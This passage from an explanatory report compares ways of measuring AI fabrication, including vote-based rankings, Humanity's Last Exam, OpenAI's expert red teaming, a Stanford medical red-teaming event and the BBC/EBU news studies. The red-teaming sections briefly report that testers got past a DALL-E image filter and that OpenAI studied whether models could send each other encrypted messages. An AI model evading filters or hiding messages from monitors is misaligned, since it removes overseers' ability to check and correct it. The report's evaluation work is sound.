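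A fabrication affects the rating only if it changes votes. Suppose two models perform equally well on 90% of prompts and neither can answer the other 10% correctly. On those, model A fabricates an answer and model B responds "I don't know." Suppose also that voters choose A 10% of the time when they notice the fabrication and 80% of the time when they don't.

If one voter in five notices, A wins 66% of the votes on those prompts and 51.6% overall, which gives it a rating lead of about 11 points. If four in five notice, A falls about 18 points behind. The two models are level when 43% of voters notice. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows that the same habit can raise or lower a model's rating depending on who votes.

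Arena also has an expert ranking, which uses prompts that call for specialist knowledge. The person who writes the prompt also votes, so a specialised prompt is weak evidence that the voter knows the subject. A patient can paste in a pathology report without understanding it, and a specialist may ask a question because they don't know the answer.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, medically trained people judged health answers better than lay people did, but they still missed many faults. Ranking models by experts' votes would therefore probably reduce the reward for fluent false answers without removing it.

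Web access doesn't make up for a lack of training either. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. Artificial Analysis reports that experts with PhDs answer 65% of GPQA's questions correctly, while skilled people from other fields answer 34% correctly, even with the web. These figures don't measure how well people judge a model's answers, but someone who can't find the right answer will have trouble recognising a convincing wrong one.

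Specialists and voters also look at different things. Liu and colleagues' graders rated the engine with the worst citations the most useful, even though they had just read its answers with the citations in view. Ordinary voters have even less reason to open a source, because nobody asks them about it.

Votes are better suited to tasks without a right answer. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses blind votes to rate models that build interactive 3D scenes.

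### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam uses questions from specialists instead of votes. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it because leading models were scoring over 90% on older tests. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for prizes totalling $500,000.

The organisers kept questions that leading models had failed. Each question is multiple-choice or has a short answer, and a quick web search should not be enough to answer it. *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025), the first account of the test, describes 3,000 questions in dozens of subjects. The final version has 2,500. Scale AI says it replaced some of the questions it removed with others from a backup pool.

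Like specialists who test a model independently, the contributors asked about the subject they know best. But they had a financial incentive to find questions that models get wrong, and these may differ from the questions people in their field normally ask. The exam questions also need answers that a grader can mark quickly, which excludes requests such as "Summarise the evidence on both sides".

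Keeping only the questions that models fail also increases the share with a wrong answer key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong key. The models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, which leaves 190 that they fail. They also appear to fail all 50 with a wrong key, since a correct answer does not match it. The share of wrong keys among the questions that remain is:

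50 ÷ (190 + 50) ≈ 21%

If 5% of the questions submitted to an exam had a wrong answer key, and models could answer 95% of the sound questions, about half of the questions the models failed would have a wrong key. These figures are made up, not estimates for Humanity's Last Exam, and a careful review would catch many of the errors. But the example shows why an exam that keeps only the questions models fail needs more checking than an ordinary one, and why it needs fresh checks as models improve.

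The specialist who wrote a question is not always the best person to check it. In Chandra and colleagues' study, for example, physicists wrote faulty solutions. A second specialist who solves the problem without seeing the answer key could find such errors earlier.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its general index with HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half testing reasoning. The distinction is useful for studying fabrication because a model can fail a reasoning question even if it can state every relevant fact correctly.

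Scores have risen quickly. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for OpenAI's o1. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports 53% for Claude Fable 5, the record at the time.

GPT-4o's 97% failure rate partly reflects how the questions were chosen, since any model that helped select them would score close to zero, however well it did on ordinary ones. Many of the failures must also be wrong calculations or faulty reasoning, which involve no invented source or event, so the rate doesn't measure how often GPT-4o fabricates.

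Some failures are refusals rather than wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions, so refusals could account for up to 9 of the 47 points it lost. Refusals had a much larger effect when the evaluation company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

A model may also choose the right option on an exam and support it with a paper that doesn't exist. The answer would earn full marks on the exam, but a specialist who read the explanation might give it a lower score.

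### What each method catches

A fabrication that one method misses can be easy to find with another:

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist reads a long answer | False claims about the field, missing evidence | References nobody opens, rare failures |
| Hired graders check citations | Sources that don't support the text | Falsehoods copied faithfully from a source |
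| Short factual questions | Differences in recall and in willingness to guess | Inventions beyond the requested fact |
| Users vote | Unhelpful or unclear answers | Fabrications that voters don't recognise |
| Specialists submit exam questions | Limits of advanced knowledge and reasoning | Invented support for a correct answer |

Short factual tests miss fabrications partly by design. Haas and colleagues instruct their model grader to consider only the part of an answer that responds to the question. In one of their examples, a model correctly names a governor of Assam but gives him a term a year longer than the one in the question, and the answer still counts as correct. This rule makes grading more consistent, but it ignores extra details that a specialist would want to check.

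The main advantage of a benchmark is its size. With 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger set, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, far less than with a specialist's ten questions. Benchmarks also give every model the same questions, which specialists testing on their own seldom do.

Specialists can improve a benchmark if they join early enough. Norman and colleagues worked with a political consultant to write questions about voting. They wrote their medical questions themselves from public resources, and a physician supplied only the diagnoses. The researchers conclude that experts need to take part from the start, because outsiders don't know which aspects of a subject are worth testing.

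Some tests now look for fabrication in longer work. Artificial Analysis' version of a test by the legal AI company Harvey has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. It checks each document against the source material, and a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a senior lawyer would judge the work than using an average score, in which good writing can make up for an invented case.

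### Do the methods rank models alike?

Closed-book tests that mainly reward correct answers gave similar rankings in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on Haas and colleagues' revision of SimpleQA and on the closed-book part of Cheng and colleagues' FACTS, and both models scored well above the Claude Opus model included in each test. These results are less independent than they seem, because Google researchers built both tests. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflect users' interests, but they too kept the ones that were hard for models.

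The penalty for wrong answers changed that order. Claude 4.1 Opus led AA-Omniscience, while GPT-5's accuracy of 39% and hallucination rate of 81% give it a net score of about −10. The three tests used different versions of Claude, but the recalculated SimpleQA results show that a change in scoring alone can move a model several places in the ranking.

General ability is also an unreliable guide to factual reliability. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did better on AA-Omniscience than several models with higher scores for general ability. When Artificial Analysis launched its revised general index in October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, but Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience. The rankings differed even though AA-Omniscience results make up 15% of the index, which builds in some agreement.

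In November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked the model first on the general index, with a score of 65. A lawyer who wants to avoid invented cases would still need to know how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

It is harder to say whether specialists would rank models in the same order as crowds. YouChat is the only system that both Liu and colleagues and Peskoff and Stewart tested, and one system is not enough to compare rankings. Guo and colleagues had specialists compare six systems, but only on superconductivity. Four of those systems could search the web, so a test without web access would be a poor comparison.

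A direct comparison would have specialists, hired graders and voters judge the same versions of at least ten models in the same month, with the same questions and search settings. The number of models matters because short rankings often agree by chance. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the correlation between two rankings must reach about 0.89 with six models, but only about 0.65 with ten.

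## How have companies and institutions organised specialists?

Few specialists working alone could test ten models in a month, and outsiders can't test a model before its release. Companies and institutions can arrange both, but they also decide who takes part, what to ask and how much to publish. OpenAI, which has described its arrangements in detail, recruits specialists mainly to look for dangerous behaviour, and checking for fabrication is a small part of their work. Outside the AI companies, medical researchers and public broadcasters each ran a large exercise that dealt directly with accuracy.

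### From GPT-4 to the Red Teaming Network

OpenAI first brought in outside experts in 2022, to test its image generator DALL-E 2. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain how the company has chosen fields since then. For GPT-4, it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading images and bias.

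GPT-4's testers discovered that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64. OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt a message for another to decipher. Open-ended testing works well for this kind of finding because one example is enough to show that a model can do something unexpected.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a standing Red Teaming Network so that it would not have to recruit testers from scratch before each major release. Its call for members listed 26 areas of interest, including chemistry, law, healthcare and linguistics. History was not listed, although the list was not meant to be complete. Applicants needed experience in a relevant field, but not with AI, and could not have conflicts of interest. OpenAI chose whom to invite to each project, paid them for their time and told them not to expect to test every model.

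Network members could commit as little as five to ten hours a year, which is very little time for measuring fabrication. The NASA experts had two hours for twelve answers. At that pace, a network member with five hours could judge 30 answers. If none contained a fabrication, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

### The white paper's four steps

Ahmad and colleagues divide a red-teaming campaign into four steps, the first of which is choosing the people. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company's staff set the initial priorities because they know the most about the model, and outside experts then refine or widen them. Each area comes with suggested questions, which in medicine and law include whether hallucination has increased, "particularly of citations". To answer that, a specialist has to give the old and new models the same requests.

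The second step is to decide which version of the model the specialists will test. They can use an early version without safeguards to see what the model is capable of, or the finished product to see what users will get. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from early versions can become outdated. This is a particular problem when testing for fabrication because the later stages of training affect how often a model guesses, so a specialist who tests an early version could measure a different fabrication rate from the one users will encounter.

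Third, the company supplies instructions, an interface and a reporting format. Some interfaces show several answers to the same prompt side by side, which would help specialists find fabrication because invented details often change from one answer to the next. A typical report contains the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, and a risk rating with reasons. Such a report can document a failure, but calculating a fabrication rate also requires a record of the answers that had no problems.

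In the last step, OpenAI's staff decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and they turn some findings into automatic tests. This procedure is better suited to forbidden content than to invented references, because an invented reference is false regardless of policy.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the method costs a lot and that its results can go out of date when the company changes the model. They also warn that specialists with early access may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. They predict that specialists will need to know more as models improve. The experience of physicists supports this, since some found errors in their own solutions after GPT-6 Astra's output contradicted them.

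### SME probing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) presents subject-matter expert (SME) probing as one of three kinds of outside assessment, alongside evaluations by independent organisations and reviews of the company's own methods. It distinguishes SME probing, which surveys experts about what the model can do, from red teaming, which tests particular safeguards under pressure.

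OpenAI had previously used "red teaming" more broadly. Scientists who assessed the o1 models' abilities in laboratory work counted as red teamers in the 2024 white paper, though their task sounds closer to SME probing. In its 2023 call for members, OpenAI acknowledged that the term covered too many activities and said it was looking for clearer language to avoid "false assurances".

For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, experts worked through their own dangerous scenarios and rated how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. An invented step in the model's instructions should lower that rating because it would make the instructions less useful. But a low rating could also mean that the answer was vague, so readers can't tell from it how often the model fabricated. To find out, OpenAI would have to add a survey question asking experts to list any invented facts or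 sources.

### Confidentiality, approval and pay

Outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements with OpenAI. The company must review and approve what they want to publish. It offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the results.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts for tests of unreleased models. Under one excerpt, assessors may use their work in non-commercial research and teaching, but they need written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. Another excerpt lifts most restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts academic findings about versions already available to the public.

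If a lawyer bound by the terms in the first excerpt found that an unreleased model invents court cases, they could not warn other lawyers without OpenAI's permission. After the release, anyone without a contract could ask the same questions and publish the answers, as Lin and Davis did, but people would already be using the model.

These terms limit the assessors' independence. The company can block publication, and outsiders can't tell how often it does. OpenAI names three reports that assessors published after its review, two on GPT-5 and one on o1, but doesn't say how many it refused or delayed. The company also chooses the assessors, so those who hope to be invited back may hesitate to be harsh, even if their pay doesn't depend on results. However, OpenAI said in 2023 that it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns.

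OpenAI's main reason for confidentiality is to let assessors see material the company would otherwise keep private. Some organisations testing GPT-5 had access to early versions, versions with fewer safeguards and the model's written reasoning. The company says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy, and that payment helps keep outside assessment sustainable. Ahmad and colleagues add that publishing a way round a safeguard could help people misuse a model.

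The security argument is strong when a specialist has found a way to defeat safeguards, but weak when they have found an invented citation, which gives an attacker nothing useful. The company also doesn't need a veto to check accuracy, since it could send corrections or publish a reply. OpenAI could meet much of the criticism by letting specialists publish the fabrications they find as soon as a model is released, and by reporting how many requests to publish it has refused.

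Some outside groups want testers to be more separate from AI companies. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, cites the head of Microsoft AI as saying that companies should submit to independent auditors, who should have access to their systems but must not be embedded in the companies. Full Fact agrees. However, a fully independent tester usually has to wait for the public version of a model.

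### Google's work with physicists

Other developers also use outside testers, and Ahmad and colleagues cite published accounts of red teaming from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The superconductivity study that Google described in March 2026 was more open than OpenAI's SME probing, because it covered other companies' products as well as Google's and the results appeared in a scientific paper.

That study used products that were already available, so it raised fewer confidentiality problems than a test of an unreleased model would. But it came too late to affect the release of the versions it tested.

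### A red-teaming event in medicine

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Stanford University, organised specialists without a developer in charge. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, they brought together 80 people, including clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. The participants wrote prompts based on realistic clinical work, such as drafting a letter to a patient or extracting billing codes from a doctor's notes.

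They labelled an answer inappropriate if it was unsafe, breached privacy, contained a factual error or showed bias. Six medically trained reviewers then rechecked the answers. Two judged each prompt and a third settled disagreements, according to Chang and colleagues' project page.

The published results cover 376 prompts and four versions of ChatGPT, which makes 1,504 answers. The team tested GPT-4o after the event.

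| Version | Inappropriate answers | Answers with factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 (25.8%) | 56 (14.9%) |
| GPT-4 | 62 (16.5%) | 27 (7.2%) |
| GPT-4 with web access | 67 (17.8%) | 32 (8.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 77 (20.5%) | 41 (10.9%) |
| All four | 303 (20.1%) | 156 (10.4%) |

Factual errors were the most common problem, appearing in just over half of the inappropriate answers. A third showed bias, almost a quarter were unsafe and a tenth breached privacy. Some had more than one fault.

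The four versions differed statistically significantly (p = 0.0078), mostly because GPT-3.5 did so badly. The same test on the other three gives a p-value of about 0.35, so GPT-4o's higher rate than GPT-4's could easily be chance.

Chang and colleagues use "hallucination" for any factual inaccuracy, so 10.4% is not a fabrication rate. One of their examples is an arithmetic mistake. A doctor asked GPT-3.5 for the due date of a patient whose last period began on 1 September. It correctly said to add 280 days, which gives a date in early June, but it answered 30 November.

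Other answers did contain inventions. When GPT-3.5 was asked for people with symptoms like those of a patient with a runny nose and a tight chest, its answer included the claim that the actor Morgan Freeman had bronchitis while filming. A reviewer noted that this was undocumented. The same answer was correct that Leonard Nimoy had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so the reviewer had to check each name separately.

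In another case, GPT-4 gave three references to support its advice on counselling a man with severe joint pain. All three papers exist in the journals it named, but none supports the advice. One argues for better access to pain treatment, one is about medicine in general, and the third compares therapy with antidepressants as treatments for depression.

The share of answers with factual errors also varied by task. It was 16% for fact-checking and 15% for summarising a text, but only 6% for treatment plans. Treatment plans still accounted for 33 of the 71 unsafe answers, so their low rate of factual errors is little reassurance about safety.

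### Did the later versions get worse?

Chang and colleagues found that updated models responded inappropriately to 81 of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, or 29%. Their summary gives this share as 21.5%, but that is 81 out of all 376 prompts.

The count also includes every prompt on which at least one of the three later versions failed. The published totals allow the same comparison in the other direction:

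Appropriate with GPT-3.5, inappropriate with at least one later version: 279 − 198 = 81

Inappropriate with GPT-3.5, appropriate with at least one later version: 97 − 12 = 85

All four versions answered 198 prompts appropriately, and all four failed on 12. By this loose standard, slightly more prompts improved than got worse. Each later version also gave fewer inappropriate answers overall than GPT-3.5.

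The first number grows as more versions are added, because each version is another chance to fail. On the project page, which leaves out GPT-4o and covers 382 prompts, the share is 11.8%. Some of the changes must be random, because each version answered each prompt only once. Running GPT-3.5 twice would have shown how often the same model gives an appropriate answer and then an inappropriate one.

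Still, the 81 cases are a useful warning to hospitals that a new model with a better average may not handle every task the old one handled well. A hospital should therefore rerun its own prompts before switching.

The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (2026) counts red teaming among the ways to reduce hallucinations and includes Chang and colleagues' event as one of seven red-teaming studies. But the event only found errors. To reduce them, a developer would have to change the model, or a hospital would have to change how it uses the model. Chang's team published its prompts, answers and reviewers' comments, which others can use for either purpose.

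### The broadcasters' studies

The BBC asked its journalists to judge AI answers about the news and published the results in February 2025. More than half of the answers had significant issues. Almost a fifth of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors, according to DW, the German international broadcaster.

The larger study with the EBU covered 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the participating broadcasters tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions based on what audiences had searched for. The organisers chose topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, without considering how difficult the questions were.

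271 journalists evaluated 2,709 answers to those questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, added opinions of its own, and gave enough context. A problem was "significant" if it could materially affect the answer, for instance by misleading the reader.

The share of answers with a problem rises from 45% to 81% if minor issues count too. The detailed results in the EBU report show that the assistants had different weaknesses:

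| Assistant | Any significant issue | Poor sourcing | Inaccurate facts | Faulty quotations* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

*As a share of answers that contained a direct quotation.

Gemini had by far the most answers with significant issues, yet the smallest share with significantly inaccurate facts. Its main weakness was sourcing, which includes giving no source. The study does not show that Gemini invented the most facts, though the overall figure alone could give that impression.

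Quotations come closest to a measure of fabrication, because a reviewer can compare them word for word with the source. Across the four assistants, 12% of the 1,053 answers with quotations had significant problems with them, including invented quotations, altered quotations and real quotations attributed to the wrong person. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed a statement to a city council spokesperson, but reviewers could not find the statement anywhere. It also rewrote a real quotation from the head of the workers' union.

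The journalists were often judging how an assistant had used their own organisation's reporting, an advantage that specialists in other fields may lack. To encourage assistants to use that reporting, each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible." The broadcasters also removed the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI companies from accessing their content.

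That instruction makes the results less typical of ordinary use. When Finland's Yle asked who the Pope was and requested Yle sources, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle itself, which it probably would not have done without the instruction. The journalists did not mark assistants down for using other sources, but the request may still have led to some bad citations.

The broadcasters then rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant. This would have removed false alarms but would not have caught fabrications the journalist had overlooked, so the 45% figure may be too low. However, the odd wording of the questions could have pushed it up.

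Broadcasters didn't need an AI company's approval to publish their report, but they also have a stake in the outcome. They complain in the report that AI answers may draw readers away from news sites, and ask for more control over how assistants use their content. Their use of shared criteria and anonymised answers is a better reason to trust the results than their independence from developers.

### Did the assistants improve?

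Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in mid-2025. A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison is rough because the questions were different and the second round had fewer on fast-moving stories.

Accuracy improved less. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance even if the answers were independent. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. ChatGPT's result is not very surprising, because it ran on GPT-4o in both rounds.

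Refusals fell from 13 in the first round to one in the second. Twelve of the original 13 came from Gemini. The EBU treats the drop as a sign of over-confidence, since the assistants still made many errors. But refusing to answer a question with well-known facts is also a failure, and the study did not record whether the assistants refused when they lacked an answer, so the comparison can't show over-confidence.

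The EBU wants faster and more regular tests, but in 2026 it was still using results from October 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites those figures in its report on a July event where the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for accuracy. By then, ChatGPT's free version had long since moved from GPT-4o to a newer model.

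### Public tests in 2026

A smaller test in August 2026 gave a more favourable picture of chatbots, but on a different task, spotting foreign propaganda. The US broadcaster NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the falsehood.

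*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly rejected the false premises in questions about claims that were already circulating. They did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot could reject every one of these claims and still invent a quotation when summarising an accurate news story, so the result doesn't show that the problems the EBU study found have gone away.

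Full Fact's project is closer to a continuing programme. Its fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they hand-annotated repeated answers to 22 questions. These ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Their five criteria include accuracy, openness about uncertainty, and consistency over time.

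Repeating questions daily can reveal errors that a single round would miss. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on one day in ten, and the errors fall at random, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error, but one who asks every day for ten weeks has almost no chance of missing it. Daily testing also shows how chatbots respond when the facts change. Full Fact found that some presented old policies or figures as current.

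Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. A common error was to describe rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Such answers omit a qualification rather than invent a fact, but a reader abroad is unlikely to notice the error, as a British fact-checker probably would.

Subjects that differ between countries require specialists from more than one country. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* describes a study in which experts from 15 countries assessed eight chatbots on contested social questions. The experts assessed neutrality, balance and tone as well as factual accuracy, so here too a poor assessment may not mean that a chatbot fabricated anything.

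### How the programmes compare

The programmes differ most in who controls the questions and the results:

| Programme | Who chose the questions | Who graded the answers | What the organisers published | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's red teaming | Specialists, within areas the company helped set | Specialists, then company staff | Summaries and selected examples | Several safeguards |
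| OpenAI's SME probing | Specialists | The same specialists | Summaries | No fix described |
| The medical event | Participants | Participants, then six reviewers | Prompts, answers and comments | No fix reported |
| The EBU study | Broadcasters, from audience searches | Journalists, with a second check | Results, criteria and examples | Fewer issues in the BBC's comparison, cause unknown |
| Full Fact | Full Fact | Its own team | Questions, benchmark answers and analysis | No fix reported |

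Apart from the added instruction about sources, the EBU's method of choosing questions is the most useful for estimating how often ordinary users will meet a problem. Participants in the medical event were trying to expose weaknesses, so their 20.1% is not a good estimate of the failure rate in a clinic. But they could write prompts that no search log would contain, such as a request based on a doctor's untidy notes.

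OpenAI has an advantage in fixing problems because it can change the model before release. Testers of DALL-E found that they could evade a filter on sexual images by describing something that merely looked similar, and the company strengthened the filter. After testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, OpenAI added safeguards and a test for it. Ahmad and colleagues give no example of the company reducing invented references after specialists found them.

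When outside reviewers examined OpenAI's methods for assessing the risks of its open model gpt-oss, the company kept a public record of which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. No similar record exists of how developers responded to the errors described in the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published to help them. If each developer published one, the broadcasters could retest the errors it said it had fixed.

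## Can expert probing be scaled up?

Expert probing is slow and expensive, and harder questions make it more so. Guo and colleagues believe only a small number of people in the world could answer their superconductivity questions at the level the team wanted. The panel had to grade 402 answers from the six systems, and the results came out in November 2025, almost a year after the team collected the answers. The team writes that this kind of grading "does not scale either to other fields or even to newer models".

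Expert checking is slow and expensive. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduates took around ten hours to check a little over 120 claims from ten answers, because they had to understand the cited papers first. Norman and colleagues put the price of medical, legal or scientific experts at several hundred dollars an hour. At 12 claims an hour and an assumed $300 an hour, each claim costs $25 to check. Fan and colleagues judged up to 1,500 claims per model in each of three fields. Having experts check them all would cost up to about $112,500 per model.

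Researchers have tried four ways to get more out of each expert hour. Experts can write scoring rules for a model to apply, review questions that a model has drafted, or supply answers that other teams reuse. Software can also check for some fabrications without an expert.

### Rubrics that a model applies

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't do, with points for each. The 262 physicians produced more than 48,000 criteria in all. A model grader, originally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is:

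Score = points earned ÷ maximum possible points

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, gives 5 for asking when the pain began, and deducts 6 for citing a guideline that doesn't exist. An answer that does all three scores (10 + 5 − 6) ÷ 15, or 60%. The total alone doesn't show that the guideline was invented, so anyone looking for fabrication has to read the result for each criterion.

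Once the physicians have written the rubrics, OpenAI can score new models without their help. But a rubric, like the historians' answer keys, covers only the errors its writer expected. A general criterion such as "cites no invented sources" would cover more errors, but the grader would then have to check whether each source exists.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1, as a grader, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. That is good enough for comparing the general quality of models, but it is weak evidence of how well the grader recognises an invented trial.

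### Questions that a model drafts

HalluHard saves experts time at an earlier stage by having them review questions instead of write them. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. GPT-5-mini drafted the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical ones from published guidelines. An earlier study supplied 200 of the legal questions. A model wrote the other 50 in the style of California bar exams, and a law student checked them.

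A second model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources. The grader picks out claims, searches for evidence up to five times per claim, and can open full papers as well as web pages. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. For programming questions, it looks for packages and functions that don't exist and counts hallucinations per answer instead of per claim.

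These are the percentages that failed for two leading models of late 2025:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Search helped a great deal in research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law, as did Claude in programming.

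These rates include more than fabrication, because a claim that its source only partly supports also counts as a failure. The grader even rejected one real article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. The share of references that failed is closer to a measure of fabrication. On research questions, search cut it from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude. Search also cut the share of claims without full support from their source, from 84% to 30% for Claude but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. Claude may have improved more because it cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open.

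Failures became more common later in the conversation, except in programming. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer to a research question appeared again in later answers. A specialist who asks only one question per conversation would miss this.

Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Comparing the two halves could have shown whether models fabricate more about little-known papers, but Fan and colleagues don't report separate results. The comparison might not have been reliable anyway, since a question drafted from an obscure paper can still be about something well known. One of their example questions asks how survival analysis handles incomplete observations, which a statistics textbook would explain.

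In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure real things with invented ones. Models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about works by little-known artists or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure papers because they have usually seen some trace of them.

Software can easily produce invented names, as it did for Jung and Gonen. But if models are more cautious about invented things than about obscure real ones, a test made up only of invented names will make them look safer than they are. Questions about obscure real things need answers from a specialist or a good database. A model also can't draft questions about knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what Collins's physicists tell each other.

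### Reference answers that other teams can reuse

Norman and colleagues want experts to help build open, repeatable tests that any developer can run while building a model. Their economic argument is that any number of teams can use the same expert answer. The answer also stays useful until the science or the law changes, whereas developers replace a model's weights with every generation. If an answer costs $100 to produce and 50 teams each use it to test ten models, it costs 20 cents per test.

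Their own trial shows how easily such a test can go wrong. They put their 64 questions on voting and medical diagnosis to GPT-3.5 Turbo. An automatic system scored both the model's answers and the experts' answers on 12 measures intended to indicate hallucination. In medicine, the physician's answers scored considerably worse than the model's.

The scores mostly measured style. The physician stated many facts without citing sources, which the system treated as a warning sign, while GPT-3.5's answers more often referred to recognisable medical knowledge. The physician said he would cite "med school" if he had to, but explained that doctors don't cite sources when they talk to patients.

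Replacing GPT-3.5 with a newer model would not fix this problem, which lies in the scoring. A reference answer has to serve the grader as well as the patient, so it needs sources and acceptable alternatives. Writing one is easier for voting rules, where the law usually settles the answer, than for diagnosis, where several answers may be reasonable until test results arrive.

### References that software can look up

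Checking whether an academic paper exists usually doesn't require a specialist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles.

Their software first searched for each title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic references, such as news stories, and cleaned up badly extracted titles for a second search. The team searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that were still unmatched.

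Because an unmatched reference may still be real, Zhao and colleagues didn't try to decide which references were invented. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before chatbots became common:

Estimated share invented = unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots

By August 2025 the increase was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in the Social Science Research Network, a preprint server for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

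This shows how many false references people miss, not the rate at which models invent them, because authors had a chance to remove false ones before posting a paper. The team also checked the published journal versions of biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85% of those references were still there.

The method checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors can pass. It also accepts a title without a record of its own if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so it may count an invented reference as real if enough authors copy it. Zhao and colleagues found that such citation-only entries were becoming more common. They think that citing real papers for claims those papers don't contain is a more widespread problem, and that software can't yet detect it reliably.

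### Can model graders judge rare facts?

Rubrics, drafted questions and reference answers save most of the experts' time only if a model can do the grading. Rare facts are the hardest for a model to grade, because it may have no more information about them than the model it is grading.

In 2023, Malaviya and colleagues compared two automatic methods with their specialists' judgements. The first predicted whether a cited passage supported a claim. When it predicted support, specialists agreed 88% of the time, but it identified only 38% of the claims they considered fully supported. For example, it rejected a claim that calcium carbonate raises the pH of water because the passage described this effect only for alkalis in general, whereas a specialist knows that calcium carbonate is alkaline.

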